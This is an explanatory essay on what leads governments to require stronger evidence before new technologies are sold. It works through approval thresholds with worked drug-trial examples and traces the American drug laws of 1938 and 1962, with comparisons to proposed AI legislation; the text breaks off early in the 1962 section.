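# What Triggers Stronger Evidence Standards in Regulating New Technologies

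## What an evidence standard is and what it means to strengthen one

In technology regulation, an evidence standard specifies what a producer must show to sell a product or keep selling it, by what method, how convincingly and when. Standards differ widely between industries. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it based on clinical trials. But from 1976 until a reform in 2016, a company could usually start making a new industrial chemical without testing its health effects, provided it notified the government first. Standards also change over time. Regulators who have accepted producers' assurances for years may begin to require test results or approval before sale, and sometimes they later require less.

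The causes of stronger evidence standards matter in practice to anyone deciding whether to wait for proof of harm. If governments tighten standards only after people have died, a campaign for tighter rules before any deaths will probably fail, and its backers would do better to draft a law and keep it ready. If scientists and agencies can raise a standard through steady work, without deaths, then those who choose to wait bear some responsibility for the harm in the meantime. Some harms may also be irreversible, which makes learning from accidents a poor plan. In *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug-style regulation would suit advanced AI, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn that the most severe AI risks could create conditions "from which it is hard to escape".

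*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. They had published no text and were arguing over who should run the safety tests. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still waiting in committee, with a new Congress convening in January. "Stronger testing" can mean several things, and a senator could secure one of them without another.

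### The six parts of a standard

An evidence standard has six parts: who bears the burden of proof, when the evidence is due, the default rule, the method required, how convincing the result must be, and who runs or checks the test. A legislature or agency can change any one without changing the others. Suppose the law at first lets a company sell a new sleeping pill until the regulator shows that the pill is harmful.

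If the burden of proof shifts, the company has to show that the pill is safe. The data may be exactly the same, say the case notes of forty patients, but inconclusive notes now count against the company instead of leaving the pill on sale. *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compares two laws on this point. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act as it then stood, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to demonstrate that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could control it. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, companies have to ensure that their chemicals do no harm, and they need authorization to use substances "of very high concern". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a milder shift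 for AI, in which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would move some of the burden onto developers, but it would not by itself delay a release until they supplied the proof.

The law could also require the same case notes before launch instead of a year after, since a company whose pill is already in pharmacies has less reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies after approval. The deadline can also fall well before sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI on the model of aircraft certification, would require developers of the largest models to get permission before they start training, partly because a firm could use a finished model internally, or thieves could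 steal it, before any release.

The default rule determines what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose the sedative's maker files its notes before launch and the regulator, short of staff, never reads them. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* keeps the pill off the market, because nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but missing that deadline does not result in approval. Carpenter (2009) proposed the opposite default for mortgages, credit cards and payday loans. A commission would also have 180 days to halt a new product, but if it had not acted by then, the seller could market it.

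So far the company has submitted the same forty case notes each time. A rule about method could make them worthless, because bad sleepers often recover without treatment, and people who expect a pill to help them sleep often do sleep. In *Regulatory Information*, a guidance page, the FDA explains that a well-controlled study compares treated patients with a suitable comparison group, so that researchers can distinguish the drug's effect from spontaneous change, placebo effects, other treatments and observers' expectations. The agency's rules recognize five types of comparison group: patients given a placebo, a different dose, no treatment or another active drug, and patients from the past. The FDA expresses no general preference among them, as long as the study design is adequate to the task. Patients from the past would be a weak comparison for sleeplessness, because it comes and goes.

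Two regulators might agree on the design of a trial and still disagree about how convincing its result must be. By a common convention, a trial counts as a success if a useless drug would look that good only about one time in forty. If a regulator requires two independent trials, the chance that a useless drug passes both falls to 1/40 × 1/40, or one in 1,600. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a draft guidance that revises one from 2019, allows drug companies to submit either more than one well-controlled trial or a single one plus confirmatory evidence from elsewhere. The reassurance that the single-trial route gives depends on how good the confirmatory evidence is.

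Finally, an evidence standard covers who runs the trial and who, if anyone, checks it. Drug companies fund and direct their own trials under FDA supervision, according to *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004). The sedative's maker could do the same, pay an outside laboratory, or give the pill to a government one, without any change to the deadline, trial design or pass mark. The Senate's dispute over AI is about who runs and checks the tests. According to Stan, Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wants any deal to require developers to have their models tested and verified in cooperation with government experts.

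The parts of an evidence standard can change independently, so a standard can become stricter in some ways and laxer in others. Suppose the regulator used to require two trials of the sedative after launch, and a new law requires approval before launch but only one trial. The law is stricter about timing and the default, but laxer about how sure the regulator must be that the sedative works. Whether the new standard is stronger overall depends on which kind of failure one is more worried about.

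### Approval regulation and its neighbors

Approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a veto, is what AI proposals most often borrow from the regulation of drugs and aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. In the model in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010), the tests must also be observable and unbiased, with results that nobody can anticipate.

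Testing and veto power reinforce each other because the threat of refusal lets a regulator dictate how firms test a product, and the test results give the regulator grounds for refusing it. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard for launching a product is likely to be higher than their own. Carpenter and Ting modeled this as a game in which the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and pays for each experiment, and both see the results. At each stage the firm can experiment again, submit the product or give up. In their model, the prospect of rejection deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator cannot screen out those just below its standard.

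A disclosure duty does not let a regulator veto a release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on those results. A June 2026 House bill would likewise require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Disclosure can be a step toward requiring approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies begin by sharing their own test results, that independent bodies later run tests too, and that regulators might eventually decide whether to authorize release.

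Conformity assessment differs from approval, although both come before sale. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be checked against set requirements before they go on the market, in many cases by the provider itself. Carpenter and Ting wrote about entry rules in general, but the distinction they draw helps here. A firm that meets ordinary entry rules can usually start selling, whereas in approval regulation it must prove its case to an official who has discretion to turn it down.

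Under liability, injured people sue after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make producers careful beforehand. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft bill that would make such suits against AI developers easier. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether to require proof before sale or rely on lawsuits afterwards, and the Cato Institute summarizes both sides. Critics of approval hold that it raises the cost of entry and that litigation is more efficient, while defenders reply that approval gives buyers confidence in little-known firms and so encourages entry. A country can use both, as the United States does with drug companies, which need the FDA's approval and can still be sued.

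Some powers are borderline cases of approval regulation. Carpenter (2009), in *Approval Regulation*, observes that an ability to remove products quickly can approximate a veto over their entry. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Unless compulsory tests inform that decision, this is an emergency power rather than approval regulation. The Senate draft would qualify as approval regulation if the tests became mandatory and the decision to block a model was based on their results.

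### Two meanings of evidence, and two sources of a demand

In these debates, "evidence" can mean two things. A producer must give the regulator evidence about its product, for example on whether a sedative slows people's breathing. A government also wants evidence before it makes a rule, for example on whether sedatives harm enough people to justify requiring every maker to run trials. Someone can favor very strict trials for each sedative and still think that a handful of worrying cases is enough reason to require them.

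American law uses the phrase "substantial evidence" both for what a company must supply and for what an agency needs to justify a rule. In the drug statute, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) quotes, it means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and the company has to supply them. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's rule phasing out most uses of asbestos because the agency lacked "substantial evidence" for it, as GAO recounted in 2009.

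Under the old chemicals law, the evidence the EPA could demand from companies depended on the evidence it already had. According to GAO, before the agency could order a company to test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were insufficient, and also that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure were substantial. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called this a "classic Catch-22" in testimony, because the agency needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could require tests to find out. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2009 it had issued rules to control five existing chemicals. How much a government should know before it acts is a separate dispute, but this case shows that the answer can determine how much producers have to find out.

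Legal authority to demand evidence is also separate from the technical content of the demand. Under the drug law of 1938, the FDA judged new drugs on safety alone. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the agency told the maker of Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims of effectiveness, then let the application take effect anyway. The FDA had no power to refuse a drug for weak evidence of effectiveness until Congress amended the law in 1962. The amended statute required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but didn't specify what they were, so the FDA had to define them by regulation. A federal appeals court remarked on the breadth of such phrases in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*.

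Regulators usually get the authority to require evidence from a legislature on an identifiable date, but the methods for producing that evidence develop over many years in laboratories, hospitals and statistics departments. The reason regulators can require drug companies to run controlled trials may therefore differ from the reason the trials are designed as they are.

### What counts as a trigger

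A trigger is an event or pressure without which the standard would not have risen when it did, or in the form it took. Identifying one requires estimating what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same. The fact that a disaster came shortly before a reform is not enough to show that it triggered the reform.

Suppose the sedative kills sixty people, and a year later the legislature requires controlled trials of every sedative before sale. If a bill requiring trials was already going to pass, the deaths triggered the timing of the standard. If the pending bill required only a warning label and the deaths led legislators to require trials instead, they triggered its content. If there was no bill and nothing else would have produced one, they triggered its existence. Each claim needs different evidence. Drafts and vote counts from before the deaths bear on timing,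 and a comparison of early drafts with the final text bears on content. Existence is the hardest to establish, because it means ruling out every later event that might have led to the same standard. The closest thing to a test is to see whether a country without such deaths passed a similar law.

There are two competing explanations for why evidence standards rise. In the catastrophe explanation, a visible disaster makes it politically damaging to leave them alone. In the gradual-pressure explanation, scientists, agencies, courts and producers slowly build the methods, powers and expectations that make a stronger standard workable. *Certified Safe* presents the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 as the product of two tragedies, but it mentions that Congress had favored drug-safety legislation for some time before the first tragedy, which suggests that the tragedy affected when the law passed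 more than whether it passed. Carpenter and Ezell attribute the same laws to advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials "combined with particular regulatory crises". The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, since a disaster can determine when a law passes even if researchers had been working out its content for years.

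## Why a regulator would ask for more evidence: the costs of two kinds of error

A regulator deciding on a new product can approve a bad one (a Type I error) or refuse a good one (a Type II error). *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives a drug example of each. The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis drug, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, reached American patients late, and critics blamed the FDA for deaths in the meantime. A regulator could eliminate either error alone by refusing or approving everything, but to reduce both at once it needs better evidence, which takes time and money to produce.

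### The approval threshold

How sure a regulator should be before it approves a product depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the product is good. Let B be the benefit that people lose if the regulator refuses a good product, and L the loss they suffer if it approves a bad one. Refusal leaves things as they are, so it counts as zero. Approval brings B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)L. That is more than zero when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

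p > L / (L + B)

If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the threshold for approval is 50%. If a wrong approval is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, call this threshold the "myopic cutoff" because it applies when a regulator has to decide at once.

Suppose that companies develop 1,000 new sleeping pills and that one in five is good, meaning that it helps people sleep and is worth its risks. A trial detects a good pill 90% of the time and wrongly passes a bad one 2.5% of the time. The 2.5% rate is the usual convention, and FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, gives 80% or 90% as the conventional detection rate.

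Of the 200 good pills, 180 pass the trial, as do 20 of the 800 bad ones. Since 180 of the 200 pills that pass are good, the regulator can be 90% confident that any one of them is good. If L is 4B, the threshold is 80%, so one trial is enough.

A second trial would pass, on average, 162 of the remaining 180 good pills and 0.5 of the 20 bad ones. Confidence that a pill that passed is good would rise to about 99.7%. But requiring both trials would reject 38 of the 200 good pills, or 19%, compared with 10% for one trial. The calculation assumes that the trials' errors are independent. If both trials recruited the same unusual patients, a bad pill that passed the first would have more than a 2.5% chance of passing the second.

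In this example, a pill that has passed has a 10% chance of being bad, not 2.5%, because bad pills start out four times as common as good ones. Conventional trial analysis leaves out this starting share. Bayesian analysis includes it by combining a trial's results with earlier evidence, so researchers can ask how likely the treatment is to work, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains. The FDA published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical device trials in 2010, but did not publish similar guidance for drugs until the 2026 draft. Under the draft, a trial could succeed if the probability that the drug works exceeds an agreed level. One way to choose that level is to minimize the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones. In the simple case here, this gives L/(L + B).

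### Two reasons for the same stricter rule

Now suppose an approved sleeping pill kills sixty people. The regulator had thought of a bad pill as mostly a waste of money, but it now revises L from 4B to 19B, which raises the threshold from 80% to 95%. The trials are as accurate as before and the new pills are no worse, but 90% confidence is no longer enough, so the regulator asks for a second trial.

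Suppose instead that nobody dies. Over ten years, university researchers test the pills already on sale and find that only one in twenty is good. L is still 4B, so the threshold is still 80%. But if the same is true of the next 1,000 pills, only 50 of them are good. Of those, 45 pass a trial, and so do about 24 of the 950 bad ones. A pass in one trial now gives only about 65% confidence that a pill is good, which is below 80%, so the regulator again asks for a second trial.

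A disaster and a slow discovery can therefore each justify the same rule, and the text of the rule isn't enough to tell which one led to it. The reasons officials gave at the time are a better guide, since an official worried about severe harm would cite different facts from one worried about useless products. But these concerns don't always correspond to the two kinds of event, because a disaster can reveal that many products on the market are bad, and patient research can uncover a severe harm, such as a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. The FDA draft describes reasoning from the share of good products. It says that skepticism about a drug would be natural after several failed trials of closely related drugs, but that analyses with such skepticism built in have not been standard practice.

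| Situation | Threshold | Confidence after one trial | Confidence after two | Value of a second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 90% | 99.7% | 0.30B |
| After the disaster | 95% | 90% | 99.7% | 0.76B |
| After the discovery | 80% | 65% | 98.6% | 0.55B |

The last column shows the average gain from giving a second trial to a pill that has passed the first, before subtracting the cost of the trial. At the starting point, second trials would catch 19.5 bad pills, avoiding a loss of 78B, but would also reject 18 good ones, giving up 18B. The net gain is 60B, or 0.30B for each of the 200 trials. After the disaster or the discovery, a regulator without second trials would do best to refuse every pill, so the second trial is worth more.

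Even at the starting point, where one trial clears the threshold, a second would be worth having if it were cheap enough. If the cost of a trial fell from 0.4B to 0.2B, perhaps because hospitals had built networks for recruiting patients, the regulator would have good reason to demand two trials, even if the pills and its view of the harm stayed the same. Delay weakens the case for a second trial. At the starting point, one trial would be better if waiting for the second removed more than about 37% of the benefit of a good pill. After the disaster, that figure would be about 94%.

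After the disaster, the regulator could also demand a better trial instead of a second one. If a trial passed only 1% of bad pills and still passed 90% of good ones, a single pass would give about 96% confidence that a pill was good. Tests can become less informative, though, as companies learn to influence them. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers used private information to choose samples that would win approval. If companies did this well enough for 10% of bad sleeping pills to pass, confidence after one trial would fall to 69%.

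A regulator may have reason to tighten a standard if it revises its estimate of the harm or of the share of good products, or if testing becomes cheaper, quicker or less reliable. Of these changes, only a revised estimate of the harm has an obvious link to a disaster.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated both losses on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the harm of an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, using American data on the adverse effects of treatment. They set the harm of missing an effective drug at the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. In the formula above, these figures give approval thresholds of about 9% and 58%. Montazerhodjat and Lo then calculated how often a trial should let an ineffective drug pass, taking into account the losses from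 testing and delay. The rate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer, compared with the conventional 2.5%. The convention was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases they studied and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

Those results depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's generous assumptions that half of all drugs entering these trials work and that ineffective drugs for every disease do the same average harm. If only one drug in five worked, all of the recommended error rates would be lower. Their comparison between diseases is more reliable than any single figure, and it implies that a single error rate for all drugs cannot be right for all patients.

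### What firms know and what they will pay to find out

So far the regulator has faced a fixed set of 1,000 pills. In practice, companies decide which products to test and submit, and they take the regulator's requirements into account.

A bad pill has a one-in-forty chance of passing a trial. If the regulator requires one trial, a firm that knows its pill is bad will pay for it only if approval is worth more than 40 times the cost of the trial. If the regulator requires two, approval has to be worth about 1,640 times the cost of one trial. A firm that knows its pill is good will go through two trials if approval is worth more than about 2.3 times the cost of one. A two-trial rule therefore discourages firms from testing bad pills far more than good ones. If it led firms to drop half of the bad pills before testing, the share of tested pills that are good would rise from one in five to one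 in three, and passing a single trial would then give almost 95% confidence that a pill is good. But if the regulator dropped the second trial for that reason, firms would soon start testing the bad pills again.

Real firms are less certain about their own products. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm starts with only a private estimate of its product's quality, which can be wrong. A product with a high estimate needs one successful experiment to satisfy the regulator, and a product with a low estimate needs two. The regulator cannot see the estimate, so when a firm submits after a single success, it has to guess whether that success is enough. In some conditions its best response is to approve only some of these submissions, which makes submitting early risky for a firm with a low estimate. The regulator then approves some products that fall short of its standard and rejects some that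 meet it. It would make neither mistake if it knew the firm's estimate and could run the experiments itself.

The model also predicts that large firms, which can usually test more cheaply than small ones, will account for more bad approvals among products submitted early and fewer among products with a long record of testing. When testing is cheap, a firm with a doubtful product has less reason to submit it early, so the regulator trusts early submissions more. Persistence is also a weaker sign of quality when it costs little, so the regulator trusts long testing records less. Carpenter and Ting checked this against data on 1,071 drugs, treating withdrawal in another highly developed country as a sign of FDA error. Among drugs that large firms had developed slowly, errors became rarer as the firm's experience grew, as predicted. The evidence on quickly developed drugs was mixed. Withdrawal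 abroad is a rough measure of error, and the data are observational, so this is modest support for the model.

Henry and Ottaviani asked who should decide when testing stops. In their model, the firm pays for the tests and everyone sees the results, which raise or lower the estimated probability that the product is good. If the probability falls low enough, the firm gives up. They compared three arrangements, each loosely matched to a period of American drug regulation.

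Before 1938, companies could largely decide for themselves when to put a drug on the market, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In the model, such a firm stops testing as soon as the probability reaches L/(L + B), because further results could only prevent the sale. The 1938 law allowed the FDA to ask for more data. A regulator with that power requires a higher probability, since it benefits from the extra information and the firm pays for it. The standard rises because the regulator can now demand more tests, even though nobody has changed their estimate of the harm or of the share of good products.

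A higher standard also makes firms give up sooner. Suppose that approval of a sleeping pill is worth six times the cost of a trial, and that the firm knows only that one pill in five is good. If the regulator requires one trial, the pill has a 20% chance of passing, so the firm can expect to earn 1.2 times the trial's cost and goes ahead. If the regulator requires two, the chance of passing both is about 16%. The firm can then expect to earn slightly less than the cost of one trial and to spend 1.2 times that cost, so it abandons the pill before the regulator can refuse it. One in five of the pills abandoned this way would have been good.

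The third arrangement corresponds to the period after 1962, when the FDA could set standards before testing began. Henry and Ottaviani found that a regulator that can commit in advance does best by announcing a standard somewhat lower than it would otherwise require, but still above L/(L + B). This commitment keeps firms testing for longer, and both the firms and the regulator gain. The 1962 law also made effectiveness a condition of approval, which the model leaves out, so the result does not mean that the law lowered standards overall.

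In this model, stricter control can leave society worse off. If tests were free and delay harmless, a regulator that commits to a standard would eliminate both kinds of error, while firms that decided for themselves when to stop testing would get too many bad products approved. Once testing is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society is better off letting the firm decide, even though more bad products are approved, because the regulator ignores both the cost of the tests and the firm's gain from approval. A regulator that did count them might still set a very high standard for some lucrative products, to discourage firms from recruiting patients for trials with little chance of success.

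Both models assume that the regulator can see every test and knows what it costs. Carpenter and Ezell think this describes drug regulation fairly well, since companies must register a molecule before testing it on people, but that it fits advanced AI less well. They also point out that nobody may be able to assign probabilities to some AI harms. A regulator could still apply the threshold rule to those harms, but it would largely have to guess the numbers.

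### Whether officials count both errors

Many critics doubt that FDA officials weigh the two errors as society would. Doctors can often identify a patient whom an approved drug has harmed, and legislators can ask who approved it. A patient who dies while a good drug is awaiting approval may never have heard of it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that wrong refusals are also harder to correct, because they cause no specific problem that anyone can trace. In *Drug Lag*, Henninger quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize approvals and that "the message to FDA staff could not be clearer". Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) conclude that the agency puts far too much emphasis on errors of commission, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse.

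Suppose, in the example, that society's loss from approving a bad pill (L) is four times the benefit of a good one (B). Suppose also that an official takes the full blame for harm from a bad pill, but only a quarter of the blame for the benefit lost when a good one is refused. For the official, a wrong approval is then sixteen times as bad as a wrong refusal, which raises the threshold for approval from 80% to 94%. The official will demand a second trial even if it costs far more than the 0.30B it is worth.

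If the critics are right, a regulator might adopt a stricter standard after a disaster because it has new evidence of harm or because it fears blame. The regulator might have learned from the sixty deaths that sleeping pills are more dangerous than it had believed. But if toxicologists already knew that pills of this kind could stop people's breathing, and roughly how often, the deaths added little to anyone's estimate of L. They instead increased the blame that officials would face for another mistake. The new standard might then be too strict, or it might make up for years in which officials had ignored a known danger. Comparing expert estimates of L from before and after the disaster would help to separate the two explanations.

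But officials do get blamed for delay when the people waiting are organized. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" According to Henninger, the agency cleared the AIDS drug AZT within two years of the discovery that it worked against the virus. Companies also push for faster approval. Carpenter and Ting cite an FDA estimate from 1992 that an extra month on the market could earn a company an average of $10 million per drug. That year Congress let the agency charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, in exchange for rulings within twelve months, or six for priority drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the flaws in American drug review come from laws like this one, which try to balance safety against speed, rather than from any single culprit such as an inept regulator. A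 notorious delay can also damage the agency's reputation, which officials have to consider.

These pressures reduce the bias but don't remove it. AIDS patients knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, but someone who will have a first heart attack in three years has no reason to join a protest about a heart drug today. This suggests that officials will be most overcautious about products whose future beneficiaries cannot yet identify themselves, and least overcautious where a patient group or company is eagerly awaiting approval. Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the conventional 2.5% error rate. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that rate too lax for some diseases, and they note that trial designers adopted it from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

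## Disaster as a trigger: the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Both laws that created American drug approval came soon after a drug disaster. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and the following June Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused thousands of birth defects, and in October President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments of 1962. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Following the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, they describe this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the industries it governs.

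### What the catastrophe explanation claims

The catastrophe explanation consists of four claims: a disaster draws public attention to a danger; that attention overcomes the companies and other organized groups that had been blocking stricter rules; legislators then fix whatever caused the disaster; and without the disaster, nothing would have changed. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A disaster might get wide press coverage without changing any votes in Congress, or it might help pass a law that would have done nothing to prevent it.

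In a 1984 book on how attention can turn into law, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints and accidents. Experts work out proposals that may wait years for a use, while elections and the public mood change what politicians will support. When all three line up, a policy window opens for a short time and a prepared reform can pass. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon's remark that problems need "a little push" to get the government's attention. That push can come from a crisis or disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event. In his account, a disaster mostly helps proposals that are already drafted, because the window may close before anyone can write a good new one.

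Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea precise enough to test. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms people in a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much effect one will have. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters lead to little mobilization, and that a single event tends not to open a policy window on its own. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly draw attention and seldom change policy.

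According to Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, the effect of an event depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the cause is, and whether organized groups are ready to act. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. Signé also describes later work that separates the window in which an issue gets onto the government's agenda from the window in which a specific proposal passes, where vetoes and party numbers matter more than headlines.

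### The elixir and the law of 1938

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies could sell new drugs without testing them. The FDA could seize adulterated or misbranded drugs, but it had no power over a lethal drug that met its own standard of strength and carried an accurate label. A false promise of a cure was illegal only if the seller intended to defraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* gives the example of Banbar, a horsetail extract that some diabetics took instead of insulin. Its maker produced letters from grateful customers to show that he believed in it. Officials matched some of the letters to death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

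The campaign to replace the 1906 law began four years before the elixir. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is an account by Cavers, a law professor who helped FDA officials and government lawyers draft the first bill in the spring of 1933. The drafters wanted to ban false advertising and to let the FDA seize drugs that were dangerous when used as directed. They did not propose that companies test drugs before sale. They had been told to keep the existing system, in which the FDA acted after an offense. Cavers thought that licensing would protect consumers far better if it were feasible, but he doubted that Congress would have accepted it or that the science was ready. FDA's *Part II*, a history of the period, lists food standards, factory inspections and control of advertising among the changes the agency sought, but not testing before sale.

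Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it first. Makers of patent medicines, fruit growers and magazine publishers all objected to parts of it, and almost every member of the House had an affected business in his or her district. Even so, the Senate passed a version in May 1935. The House passed its own in June 1936, but the bill died the next day, when House members voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA control advertising that affected health. The Senate passed another version in March 1937. Both chambers had therefore voted for some kind of reform before anyone had taken the elixir.

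Cavers, writing five months after the law passed, said there had been "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The industries had spent years, and heavily on advertising, to win customers' trust. They feared that if they killed the bill, the public would conclude they had something to hide and reformers would soon propose another. So they tried to narrow it instead. The votes of 1935 to 1937 support Cavers's account, though he calls himself "a biased judge" and people who win a long fight may remember the victory as inevitable.

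Doctors had been using sulfanilamide safely for some time, as a tablet or powder, against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, and its laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was poisonous. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, died in severe pain as their kidneys failed. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 105, including 34 children, though another common figure is 107.

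The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the drug only because of its name. An "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine writes that the FDA could have brought no charge if Massengill had called the product a "solution".

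Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the episode to press for the new law and reminded the public that other untested drugs had been killing people for years. One of them, dinitrophenol, had killed or blinded many people and was still doing so, yet Congress had not required testing. Birkland's definition suggests that this was because the harm came gradually and in scattered places, while the elixir deaths came within weeks and had one obvious cause.

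Congress responded with a requirement that the drafters of 1933 had not asked for. Copeland introduced a separate bill that banned the sale of any drug that experts did not generally recognize as safe, unless the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a similar House bill became law as part of the main reform bill. Junod notes that the requirement to submit safety data drew relatively little discussion. Cavers calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the requirement. The deaths seem to have changed the content of the law, because Cavers adds that the elixir could quite possibly have killed people even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier bills. The FDA would only have had a better reason to seize it.

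The poisonings did much less for the rest of the bill. In January 1938, about three months later, the House voted to leave food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, whose usual penalty for a false claim was an order to stop making it. Apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overturn limits on insecticide residues. That spring they persuaded a House committee to add a provision that would have let any of the eighty-odd federal district courts block a new regulation. The secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, said his department would rather keep the 1906 law than have the bill with that provision. The House passed the bill anyway, and House and Senate negotiators softened the provision only at the end.

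Ballentine writes that the elixir hastened the law. This is plausible, because the House had let the bill sit for most of 1937, but the timing doesn't prove it. The House also failed to act in a special session that autumn, just after the deaths. The disputes over advertising and the courts ended largely in concessions to the bill's opponents, which might have allowed it to pass even without the elixir.

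Concern about the deaths did not lead to much public interest in the bill either. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir, but the press mostly ignored the legislation, which Cavers attributes largely to publishers' fear of losing advertising revenue. As far as he could find, the *New York Times* mentioned the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the bill, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

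### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1962 law began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee chaired the Senate subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, which was investigating industries where a few large firms seemed able to set prices, first steel and then prescription drugs. The most controversial part of the resulting bill would have changed drug patent rules to increase competition. The bill also proposed requiring federal licenses for drug makers and proof that new drugs worked.

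By June 1962 the bill had little chance of passing. According to a reference article from EBSCO, Congress had seemed ready to block reform or allow only mild measures before the thalidomide story became public.

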